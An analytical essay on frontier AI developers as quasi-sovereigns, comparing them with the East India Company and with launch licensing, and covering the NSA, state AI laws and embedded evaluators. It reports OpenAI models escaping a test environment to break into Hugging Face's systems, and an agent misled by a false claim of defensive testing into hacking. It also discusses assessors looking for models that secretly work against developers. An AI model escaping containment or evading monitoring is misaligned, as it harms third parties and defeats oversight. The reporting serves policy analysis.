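Nobody outside the government knows whether the NSA had already found the same weaknesses, but its reaction suggests that it takes the companies seriously as code-breakers. The agency is considering a rule that would give it a first look at any significant finding, according to *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report published by The Jerusalem Post. It would have less need for such a rule if it were sure it was years ahead of the companies.

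### War, intelligence and infrastructure

Frontier AI has a direct bearing on war, intelligence and vital infrastructure. The findings about cryptography would be enough by themselves to show this, since banks, governments and armies all rely on encryption. American agencies also use the models directly, though the extent is less clear. In April 2026 Axios could not establish what the NSA was doing with Mythos Preview, though most other users were scanning their own systems for flaws. In June the Financial Times reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to adapt the model for intelligence work. Small Wars Journal, summarizing that report, treats the model's use in attacks as unconfirmed, whereas The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* relays it as likely.

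Foreign states have used American models too, but without permission. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators told Anthropic's coding agent that it was doing defensive testing, then used it against roughly thirty organizations. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Only a few intrusions succeeded, and people had to check the agent's results because some were made up.

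### Who runs the models, and who can refuse

The closed developers run their models on servers they own or rent, and customers send requests over the internet, so a developer can choose its customers and what to sell each of them. Anthropic later widened access to Mythos to 150 organizations in 15 countries. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a similar plan for its Astra model, which had reached what the company classes as a "critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI would soon release the model broadly but at first limit the strongest hacking functions to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The Chinese company Moonshot publishes its models' weights, so it fails this test and the next one.

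A developer that runs a model may not fully control it. In July 2026 OpenAI tested several of its most capable models with reduced safeguards, in what it believed was an isolated environment. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Press reports said the models had gone rogue. Woodward and Rogoyski object that the models followed their instructions and that OpenAI had failed to enforce any boundary. On either account, a private company had unintentionally broken into another company's computers.

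A closed developer can refuse its government by writing limits into the contract or by training the model to decline certain requests. Refusal through training is new because a model, unlike a cannon, may turn down an order in the middle of an operation. The Pentagon asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", according to records described in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). Anthropic relied on contract limits when it rejected military use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Defense Department responded by naming it a supply-chain risk, which bars a supplier from certain government work.

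The leading American developers pass the test of refusal, but they have so far chosen to comply on code-breaking. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused their AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request, according to the Reuters report. Anthropic stopped in October and Google in November. Some Anthropic researchers were privately very frustrated, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the government was right to make such decisions.

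### Could the state replace them?

The result of the last test is the least clear. The US government could not build a frontier model in a few months. Universities did much of the early research with public money, but by 2022 companies were releasing all but three of the dozens of significant models in Stanford University's index, as *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay in international law, points out. Government laboratories would have to get the chips and hire the staff, most of whom work for the companies.

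But the government can switch suppliers. In August 2026 the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to an internal AI portal that already offered Google's Gemini, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. For drafting and analysis, these models are nearly interchangeable. Models are harder to substitute for hacking, at least for a few months after a big advance. The NSA kept using Mythos Preview after the Pentagon had blacklisted its maker, Anthropic, and while government lawyers were arguing in court that the company's tools endangered national security. The agency would hardly have done so if a rival's model had been as good.

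A government could also run an open-weight model on its own computers. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that this is the safest course, because no vendor can withdraw a model whose weights the government already holds. Grogan also believes that open models have caught up with closed ones, and here the evidence is against the argument. In July 2026 British and American government evaluators tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, then the most capable open-weight model at hacking. The results appear in Woodward and Rogoyski's study:

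| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Running any code the attacker wants, 41 browser flaws | 0 of 41 | about 20 of 41 |
| Average progress through a 32-step simulated attack | step 17 | step 28.5 |
| Complete takeovers of that network, ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The evaluators had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less out of them. Still, the gap was large, although Kimi K3 came out 100 days after Mythos Preview. Unnamed experts cited in Wheatley estimate that the best Chinese models are around 90 days behind, but a model can be that far behind on average and further behind on the tasks that matter most to an intelligence agency. The best open models also come mainly from China, and the Pentagon is unlikely to rely on them for secret work.

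Each leading American developer therefore passes four tests and part of the fifth. The US government could replace any one of them within months, but it could not replace them all. Each developer is thus in a weaker position than SpaceX, which has no close competitor in launch. Moonshot and other open-weight developers pass at most three tests.

### The argument that they are company-states

Several writers go further and compare AI developers with the East India Company. Their argument has five steps:

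1. Frontier AI is a strategic capability.
2. Private firms decide who gets it.
3. States come to depend on those firms.
4. Dependence weakens the states' oversight of them.
5. The firms therefore need controls made for quasi-sovereigns, meaning private bodies with some of the powers of a government.

*The Invisible Charter*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, most directly compares AI developers to chartered companies. It is mainly about poorer countries that cannot audit, copy or refuse the models they use. In its account, a country first relies on a developer's technology, then finds that the developer is setting the country's norms, and finally loses its "cognitive sovereignty". The East India Company similarly moved from trade to government. *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too*, a column in The Star by Bloomberg's Gautam Mukunda, applies the comparison to rich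 countries, starting from a G7 summit where AI executives sat with heads of government as if they were peers. Singh and Reuel note that Ian Bremmer and Vili Lehdonvirta had already described big technology firms as quasi-sovereign.

AI developers have no territory, army or subjects, which is the obvious objection to comparing them with chartered companies. Mukunda admits that no AI company has a quarter of a million people under arms, but replies that drones may make them unnecessary. That reply is weak, since AI developers do not own fleets of armed drones either. *Silicon Sovereigns* also concedes that today's technology companies may lack the East India Company's economic and military power, but considers their cultural and political influence greater. Such influence is different from economic and military power, and many newspapers have had it. A better reply is that a strategic capability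 does not require territory, since armies depend on SpaceX even though it governs nobody. The objection does show that AI developers are not company-states, which by definition governed people. There is also a practical difference in funding. The Company paid its soldiers with the taxes of Bengal, which Parliament could not easily cut off, whereas an AI developer depends on customers and investors who can leave.

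Private firms decide who gets frontier AI, but only as long as the state lets them. Developers need chips, electricity and the protection of courts, and their home government has power over all three. Singh and Reuel list what a state could do: restrict the supply of semiconductors, cut data centers off from the grid, or make developers use data centers under government control. These are crude methods, and a government that cut off a developer's electricity would also cut off its own agencies' access to the developer's models. In practice, Washington has needed only a letter or a request, and developers have had to give way faster than the directors of the East India Company ever did. In April 2026 Anthropic chose the organizations that could use Mythos Preview. In June an export order from the Commerce Department led it to withdraw its two most advanced models everywhere. By November the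 NSA had persuaded three rival companies to stop a line of research.

Dependence looks less serious where there are several suppliers, but that choice exists mainly for the United States. The Pentagon can choose among at least three developers, whereas the English company was the only English body that could hold Bengal. Woodward and Rogoyski divide the world into two "producer states", America and China, and everyone else. When Anthropic withdrew its models in June, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any remedy under their contracts. Those countries could choose among several American suppliers, but all of them were subject to the same government. A British or Brazilian ministry may have more reason to worry about depending on Washington, which can act through the company, than about depending on the company itself.

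There are also fewer independent suppliers than there appear to be, because SpaceX now develops frontier AI. Musk's xAI was a separate company when it won its Pentagon contract in 2025, but Woodward and Rogoyski now list its model as "SpaceXAI's Grok". One firm therefore belongs to two of the four kinds, providing most American launches and one of the models in the Pentagon's portal. The government could easily do without Grok, but before punishing SpaceX over it, the government would have to consider its reliance on the company for satellites. SpaceX could also use that reliance as leverage in a dispute over Grok.

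Open-weight models are another reason to doubt that countries depend on the leading developers. If a free model can do the same work a few months later, nobody has to obey a developer for long. But the leading developers also release new models every few months, so a country that relies on the free ones stays behind. A three-month delay matters little to an office waiting for a better assistant, but a country whose encryption a rival can break may lose a great deal in that time. Under the joint statement's timetable, even two of the most capable companies in the world would need until 2027 to replace their encryption.

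Evidence is mixed on whether dependence weakens oversight. In support of the claim, the public has learned little about how the government and the companies deal with each other. The Intercept had to sue for the military contracts described in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House was working with developers on safety measures that it kept secret, and that members of Congress attacked its strategy as ad hoc. Mukunda also points to money in politics. AI billionaires spent more than $29 million on a single congressional primary in New York, and he notes that in the 1770s nearly a quarter of the House of Commons owned East India Company stock or was paid by the company.

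However, the government that depended on Anthropic also blacklisted it and restricted its exports within a few months. This was harsher than Parliament's treatment of the East India Company in its first century and a half. Dependence evidently did not make officials timid, though it may have made them inconsistent, with one agency buying what another called a danger. The winner of the New York primary had co-sponsored an AI safety bill that the industry opposed, so the money did not buy that result.

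If the first four steps hold only in part, the conclusion should be narrower. *The Invisible Charter* proposes fairer access to computing power, compulsory transparency about how models behave, and interoperability with guarantees that customers can leave. These measures would help a country that buys AI from abroad, but they resemble telephone regulation more than Parliament's interventions in Bengal. They do little about code-breaking or hacking, where the developer's home government has the main interest. Controls made for quasi-sovereigns make sense for the capabilities that pass the tests and for the closed developers that run them, but a homework chatbot does not need them, even if the same company makes it.

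### Copying weights and cutting off access

Even for those capabilities, the old controls will not carry over unchanged. Whoever takes a fort or a rocket deprives its owner of it, and Calcutta could not belong to both the nawab of Bengal and the Company at once. A model's weights are a file, so someone can copy them while the owner keeps the original. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which at two bytes each would take up 5.6 terabytes and fit on one large hard drive.

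Someone who steals the weights of a closed model leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice. Recovering the stolen copy would not undo the theft, because the thief can quickly make more. The thief also escapes the filters and account checks that the developer runs around the model. But the thief does not get the many expensive chips needed to use the model on a large scale, or the people who will train the next version. A stolen model goes out of date, though the thief can do plenty of damage with it first. This makes a developer's internal security a matter of national defense, which a shipping company's seldom was.

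Once a developer publishes a model's weights, neither the developer nor any government can recall them, just as if they had been stolen. A state can suspend a launch company's license after an accident and expect the launches to stop, but it has to impose any license requirement or ban on publishing weights before they are released.

Access to a closed model works in the opposite way, because the developer can end it from a distance, and far faster than the directors in London could stop anything in Calcutta. Anthropic switched off its models for customers on every continent at short notice. It could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it cut off everybody. A rocket gives its maker no such power over a satellite that it has already delivered. (A satellite internet service such as Starlink does, since the operator can refuse to carry a user's traffic.)

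A developer can deny people the use of its model only while it keeps the weights secret, and its government's control has the same limit. While the weights stay on a few guarded servers, Washington can control foreign use of the model by giving orders to one firm, and can do so more precisely than any state controlled a chartered company. Once copies circulate, it can control very little. Public ownership, which some people propose, would not change this, because a government that took over a developer would get its servers and weights but not the copies others had made. A government could also take a copy of the weights and leave the firm in business with the original, whereas requisitioning a fort deprived a chartered company of it.

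Discoveries are even harder to contain than weights, because a person can carry one in their head. The NSA's draft rules would require security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography in the AI industry. The developers employ researchers from many countries, and those without American clearances might have to stop working on their own results. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert quoted by Wheatley, objects that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". The December findings support him, since Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses independently.

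## Supervision from inside and above

A supervised firm keeps its owners and powers, but officials read its papers, approve its decisions or work inside its offices. This arrangement suits a government that needs the firm's work but cannot do it itself. Parliament was in that position after the East India Company's conquest of Bengal, and between 1773 and 1853 it passed six main acts to supervise the Company. Since 2025, three American states have passed laws to supervise AI developers, and in late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators into their offices.

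### The rescue loan and the Regulating Act of 1773

In June 1772 a London bank failed and set off a credit crisis in Britain and the Netherlands. The Company had been covering its short-term debts by borrowing from the Bank of England, which now refused to lend it more. It also had warehouses full of unsold tea and could not keep up its yearly payments to the government for Bengal, so it asked ministers for a loan. As Srivastava notes, it had borrowed from the government before without accepting any oversight. This time the prime minister, Lord North, attached conditions to the £1.5 million loan, and the directors at first answered that they would rather go without the money.

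They had no other lender, and the Regulating Act passed in 1773. The Company's friends in Parliament did get it softened. North dropped the question of who owned Bengal, and he left the trade monopoly alone because it was the main way of bringing Bengal's wealth to Britain. The main provisions were these:

- A governor-general and four councillors would govern Bengal. Parliament named the first five in the Act itself, with Warren Hastings as governor-general.
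- They could forbid the Company's settlements at Madras and Bombay to start wars or make treaties, except in an emergency or when the directors had sent direct orders.
- The Crown would appoint the judges of a new Supreme Court at Calcutta.
- The directors had to give ministers copies of what their officers in India wrote about revenue, government and war.
- Officials could no longer accept presents from Indians, and the most senior ones could not trade for themselves.

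The Act failed first in the council, which decided by majority. Hastings, the governor-general, had an extra vote only in a tie. Srivastava writes that the Company held a majority on the council, but three of the four councillors had come from London and had not made their careers in the Company. They voted against Hastings as a bloc, and he usually lost from October 1774 until one of them died two years later.

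The exceptions were wide enough to let the Bombay government start a war with the Marathas in 1775. The Calcutta government learned of the war after it had started, condemned it, and later had to send troops to help. Parliament had also not defined whom the Supreme Court could try. By 1780 the council was using soldiers against the court's officers, and Parliament had to narrow the court's powers the next year.

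Ministers in London could read the Company's letters from India but had no legal power to change the replies, so they had to work through friends among the directors and shareholders. The directors could therefore keep Hastings in office in 1782 against the wishes of the House of Commons.

### Pitt's India Act and the Board of Control

In November 1783, the politician Charles James Fox proposed a bill to hand the Company's government, including all its appointments, to commissioners named by Parliament. The directors protested that it would seize their property. King George III, who disliked Fox and did not want him controlling so many well-paid posts, had the House of Lords defeat the bill and dismissed the ministry. The next prime minister, William Pitt, left appointments with the Company in his India Act, which passed in 1784.

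The Act created a Board of Control of six commissioners, all members of the king's Privy Council, who could see every paper on government, war and revenue. The directors kept control of trade, but they had to submit each dispatch on those three subjects to the Board in draft and, if the Board rewrote it, send the new version. On war and diplomacy, the Board could send secret orders through a committee of three directors, who could not tell their colleagues. Shareholders lost the right to overturn a decision that the Board had approved, and the king could recall anyone serving in India.

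These powers fixed most of what had gone wrong since 1773. Ministers no longer needed friends on the Company's board to change its policy. The Act also cut the council to three members besides the governor-general, so that he needed only one ally, and from 1786 he could overrule the whole council. In 1787 the directors tested the Board by refusing to pay for four regiments that ministers wanted to send to India. Pitt responded by passing another act, which declared that the Board could charge the Company for them.

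Supervisors in London could not overcome their distance from India. The Act required savings on posts there, but the directors admitted that they often could not find out what a post was worth, and they left Hastings to decide which ones to cut. The Board, also in London, knew no more than the directors about what the posts were worth.

### The charter renewals of 1793 to 1853

Ministers had needed a financial crisis to pass the first act and a scandal to pass the second. The later acts came on a schedule, because the Company's trading monopoly would lapse every twenty years unless Parliament renewed it. Since the Company had to ask for each new law, Parliament could change the terms without proving misconduct or taking away anything the Company still had a right to. Before some of these renewals, select committees spent years questioning witnesses and printing the Company's records.

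The Charter Act of 1793, passed a few months into a war with France, changed little. It renewed the monopoly for twenty years, reserved a little space on the Company's ships for private merchants, and made the Company pay the Board's salaries. In 1813 Parliament opened the trade with India to all British merchants but left the Company its monopoly on tea and on trade with China. It also declared the Crown sovereign over the Company's territories, which North had avoided doing forty years before.

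The Act of 1833 ended the Company's trade altogether. The Company would govern India in trust for the Crown for another twenty years, and its shareholders would receive a fixed dividend of 10.5 percent, paid out of Indian taxes. In 1853 Parliament let the Company continue governing, but only until Parliament decided otherwise. The Crown now chose six of the eighteen directors, and competitive examinations replaced the directors' right to hand out civil posts in India. Parliament abolished Company rule in 1858.

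The expiry dates gave Parliament leverage, which it used mostly to benefit people who could come to London. Merchants in Liverpool and Glasgow wanted the Company's trade, lobbied for it at each renewal, and got it in two steps. The people of Bengal had no vote and could not easily testify, and under the acts their taxes paid both the supervisors and the shareholders. Renewals did discipline the Company, as Marcuzzi and Terzi argue, but the two acts that did most to control its government, in 1773 and 1784, were not renewals.

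### The impeachment of Warren Hastings

Parliament also tried to punish Hastings personally. He returned to England in June 1785, and the directors unanimously thanked him for his services. In February 1786 Edmund Burke, who had defended the Company's privileges in the 1760s, opened an inquiry into Hastings's conduct. The Commons impeached Hastings, which meant that they would prosecute him and the Lords would judge. The charges included his treatment of the raja of Benares, extortion from the princesses of Awadh, and bribery.

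The trial opened in February 1788, with tickets selling for as much as £50, and ended in 1795, when the Lords acquitted Hastings. By then many of the peers who had heard the opening speeches had died or stopped attending, and only 29 voted. Burke had expected to lose because of the Company's connections in Parliament. The Company had shown little alarm. Its directors' minutes did not even mention the Commons' vote to impeach. After the acquittal it gave Hastings a pension.

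The trial therefore failed as a punishment, and it came too late to restrain Hastings, who had already left office. He also had a strong defense, since he had held on to British India during a war in which Britain lost America. Parliament had cleared Robert Clive in 1773 for a similar reason.

The better argument for impeachment is that it deters misconduct. Srivastava thinks the trial helped establish that the Company had to answer to Parliament for its misdeeds, and it certainly made those misdeeds famous. Officials in India became less corrupt in these years, but probably more because of Lord Cornwallis than because of the trial. After becoming governor-general in 1786, he raised their salaries and barred tax collectors from private trade. Officials in Bengal could also see that Hastings had stayed free, though the trial had ruined him financially.

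### How well supervision worked on the Company

Company officials stopped using public power so openly for private profit, and after 1784 the Company usually followed the ministry's policy once orders arrived. But it kept conquering, although Pitt's Act had renounced "schemes of conquest and extension of dominion". It fought Mysore in 1789–92 and again in 1798–99, and by the 1820s it dominated most of India. Governors-general could call any war defensive, and ministers seldom gave back the territory these wars won. The Board could make the Company follow government policy, but this did little for Indians when the government itself was content with more territory.

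Supervision came after serious harm. Parliament acted three years after the worst of the Bengal famine, and what prompted it was the Company's debts.

Very little activity moved to another country's jurisdiction, because the Company could not take Bengal with it. Many of its employees, however, sent their fortunes home through the Danish and Dutch companies to avoid attention in London. The British state kept full use of the Company's capabilities. The Company's soldiers fought for Britain in Egypt in 1801 and took Java from Napoleon's Dutch allies in 1811.

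### American state laws on frontier AI

California passed the first American law on frontier AI safety, SB 53, in September 2025. The law firm Goodwin (2025) lists its main duties. The most advanced developers must publish a transparency report on their models and a safety framework explaining how they will assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also share their risk assessments, report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and protect employees who raise concerns. The attorney general can seek civil penalties, according to another firm, Morrison Foerster (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier, and an analysis for the California Legislature called SB 53 "very light-touch".

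New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, and lets that office write further rules, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

The New York law became weaker before it was finalized. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the original bill let the attorney general read developers' unredacted safety protocols. In the final version, developers send their reports to the new office instead. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The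 law defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so even the higher fine is less than one percent of a year's revenue.

The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test and materially raises catastrophic risk. (IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* reproduces the wording.) Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so a developer might not have to report a similar break-in under this definition.

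The officials in both states work for the government, so developers cannot dismiss them. But they mostly see documents that developers write for them, whereas Lord North's ministers received the letters that the Company's officers had sent home. The officials can publish mainly summaries of incidents. Neither office can block a model's release, since that would be licensing. Federal review before release is separate.

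Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). An auditor can check a developer's promises against its records, which an official reading a published framework cannot do. But if Illinois follows financial auditing practice, each developer will choose and pay its own auditor.

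### METR inside Anthropic

A company volunteered the deepest access so far. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. On October 15 the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Six METR employees received desks, company equipment and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can, however, require redactions in categories set in advance, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

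Three weeks later METR published two reports under a broader rule, which let Anthropic redact any information that was not already public. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been removed, and it listed which kinds it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much is missing but must take the conclusions largely on trust.

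The other report is better evidence of independence because METR publicly disagreed with the company it was reviewing. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR had worked inside developers before, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models for *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

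Anthropic compared the arrangement with resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. The comparison is too generous, because an examiner works for a public regulator that can demand records by law and restrict what the bank does, and the bank cannot dismiss the examiner. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that, as METR acknowledges, some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies. METR's November reports, which came out after Gyges wrote, answer part of the criticism about independence but not the one about authority.

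Funding raises a similar difficulty. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they examine and not to depend on it. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also announced that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture ordinarily helps clients adopt AI, so it has more reason than METR to stay on good terms with a developer.

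### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise on September 12, after the Hugging Face break-in had become public. Ten days later the company published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors to work to. These included time for OpenAI to fix problems before anyone published them, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. On November 16 OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

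- Apollo Research is placing six people at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models secretly work against their developer's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehavior in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for deception and manipulation.
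- Goodfire will analyze the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce gave the clearest account of its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on any request for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are often the most capable. But it takes no payment, will report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

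Apollo Research cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it by other means. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must bring OpenAI in before any substantial conversation. This requirement could discourage the employees an assessor would most want to hear from.

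Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors, since nobody had forced OpenAI to admit any, but concludes that the program does not meet Altman's promise. That judgment seems fair. Mowshowitz also thinks that Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work.

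### These supervisors and the Board of Control

| Supervisor | Who chooses it | What it may see | May it publish? | Can it stop anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board of Control, 1784 | The Crown | All papers on government, war and revenue | Mainly through Parliament | Yes, by rewriting orders |
| California and New York offices | The state | Reports by developers | Mainly summaries | No, but violations can lead to fines |
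| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Much of what the company's own risk assessors see | Yes, with redactions | No |
| Assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI | Selected models, records and staff | Yes, with redactions and other limits | No |

The modern supervisors resemble the ministers of 1773, who could read the Company's letters but not change the replies. However, they can get information sooner than those ministers or the Board could. An assessor in Anthropic's offices can examine a model while it is still in training, whereas the Board read about wars months late. An order to pause a training run could also take effect the same day, if someone had the authority to give it.

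Publication partly makes up for the lack of authority. METR's report on Anthropic led to public calls for new regulation within days, and a developer that ignored a serious warning would have to explain itself to customers and legislators. But publication works best when readers can recognize a bad result. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that they often cannot yet, because there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and companies seldom make claims precise enough to check. An assessor's verdict then rests on judgment, and redactions remove the information others would need to judge for themselves.

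There is little evidence yet that the assessors have changed what developers do. Both companies reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, but Cotra was already describing the slowdown in September, before METR's team was in place at Anthropic. The assessors arrived after the first serious incidents but before any catastrophe. Supervision has not driven development elsewhere, and the government has kept its access to the models.

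The assessors' tasks are also narrower than those of the Board, which decided on war and peace. Assessors examine how models behave and how quickly AI is speeding up research. They have no say in which governments may use a developer's best hacking model or in what happens to a newly discovered weakness in encryption, and those are the decisions that make a developer's capability state-level.

Parliament's act of 1793 offers one answer to the funding problem: it made the Company pay for its supervisors without letting it choose them. Anthropic has promised to propose by December 15, 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. For now the time limits favor the developers, since Transluce will need OpenAI's agreement to continue after six weeks, whereas the Company had to return to Parliament every twenty years to keep its privileges.

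## Licensing of rocket launches and the case for licensing AI

The officials and assessors who supervise AI developers can describe a danger, but they lack a licensing authority's power to stop a release. The United States has licensed private rocket launches since 1984, and today it checks each one against a published limit on expected casualties. Several politicians and the head of Anthropic want the government to have similar powers over AI. In June 2026 President Trump offered developers voluntary testing instead.

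### Why governments answer for private rockets

The *Outer Space Treaty* of 1967 was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to keep companies out of space, and the United States, which wanted to let them in. Under Article VI, companies may operate in space, but each state bears international responsibility for what its companies do there, and their activities require its "authorization and continuing supervision". Under Article VII, a state is liable for damage that a space object causes to other countries if the state launched the object, procured the launch, or provided the territory or the launch site. A 1972 convention made this liability absolute for damage on the ground, so a state must pay even if it was not at fault.

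In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada, and the Soviet Union later paid three million Canadian dollars. If an American company had launched the satellite, Canada would have claimed compensation from the US government, because the Outer Space Treaty makes governments liable for damage from private launches. European rulers had valued being able to deny responsibility for what privateers and chartered companies did. The treaty removed that option in space, which gave even governments that dislike regulation a reason to inspect a rocket before it flies.

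West Germany had no launch licensing law in the mid-1970s, when the West German company OTRAG leased about 100,000 square kilometers of Zaire as a rocket range. The Soviet Union accused the West German government of using the company to develop missiles. Zaire expelled OTRAG in 1979, and the company moved to Libya.

### The Conestoga flight and the act of 1984

On September 9, 1982, a Texas company called Space Services launched the first privately funded American rocket, Conestoga I, from a cattle company's land on Matagorda Island. The rocket was 37 feet long and climbed 195 miles before falling into the sea (Hannah, 1982, *The Launch of Conestoga I*). To get permission, the company had to deal with 18 government agencies and 22 federal statutes, according to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The State Department, for example, treated the launch as an arms export. Klaus Heiss quipped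 in 1983 that it would be easier to start a private space program in the Soviet Union (quoted in Michaud, *Space Commercialization and the New Entrepreneurs*).

In February 1984 President Ronald Reagan put the Department of Transportation in charge of private launches. Congress confirmed this in October with the Commercial Space Launch Act, which covered licensing, liability insurance and the use of government launch sites, as the FAA's *Commercial Space Industry* explains. Later space laws have mostly amended this act, according to The Space Review. The act helped the industry because firms now needed one main permission, instead of having to search the whole government for approvals.

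U.S. Congress' *Public Law 98-575* (1984) required the secretary of transportation to "encourage, facilitate, and promote" private launches as well as license them. The FAA, which took over this work in 1995, once had a similar duty to promote aviation. Congress removed that duty in 1996, after a fatal airliner crash raised doubts about it, but kept the duty to promote private space launches.

Licensing alone could not create a launch industry. American firms showed little interest at first because they could not compete with the subsidized space shuttle. After the shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, Reagan took most commercial satellites off the shuttle, and the first licensed launch followed in March 1989.

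### The steps of a launch license

The FAA has 180 days to decide on a complete application. It goes through five steps:

1. In the policy review, the FAA asks the Defense Department, the State Department and others whether the launch would harm national security, foreign policy or treaty obligations.
2. In the payload review, it examines what the rocket will carry, except where another agency already regulates the payload or the US government owns it.
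3. In the safety review, the company models how the rocket could fail at each point of its path. It must show that it can keep the risk to the public within the limits, usually with a system that destroys a rocket that goes off course.
4. In the environmental review, the FAA considers effects such as noise and damage to wildlife.
5. Finally, the FAA sets the amount of insurance. It estimates a loss so large that claims by outsiders have only a one-in-ten-million chance of exceeding it, and the company must insure itself up to that amount or $500 million, whichever is lower.

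If claims exceed the required insurance, the government covers the next $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, roughly $4 billion today, if Congress appropriates the money. The company is liable for anything above that. If a company had to buy $200 million of insurance and its rocket did $2 billion of damage, insurers would pay the first $200 million and taxpayers the other $1.8 billion. Congress introduced this indemnity in 1988 as a temporary measure and has extended it repeatedly. It is a subsidy, though by the mid-2020s the government had never paid a claim.

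The license protects people who are not involved in the launch. Congress has barred the FAA from regulating the safety of paying passengers until 2028, with narrow exceptions, so that the industry can gain experience before the government writes rules.

### The casualty limit

The central safety rule limits the expected number of casualties among the public, meaning deaths and serious injuries, to 0.0001 per launch, or one per ten thousand launches. In its simplest form, the calculation multiplies the chance that the rocket fails over land by the area in which its debris would hurt anyone standing there and by the number of people per square kilometer.

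Take a rocket with a 0.02 chance of failing over land, a casualty area of 0.001 square kilometers (about four tennis courts) and a path over countryside with 5 people per square kilometer:

0.02 × 0.001 × 5 = 0.0001

This launch is exactly at the limit. Over a suburb with 500 people per square kilometer, the same rocket would exceed the limit a hundredfold, and could meet it only if its chance of failure fell to one in 5,000. No orbital rocket has a record that good, which is why launch sites are on coasts or in deserts. A real analysis divides the flight into short intervals and the ground into small cells, and adds up the products. A separate rule caps each person's risk at one in a million.

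If a hundred launches a year were all at the risk ceiling, they would hurt about one member of the public per century. The ceiling is a political choice about how much risk is acceptable, but each factor in the formula is based on evidence. Failure rates come from launch records, the spread of debris from physics, and the population from a census. A new rocket has no record, so its failure rate is estimated from the early flights of comparable rockets.

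### Enforcement against Swarm and SpaceX

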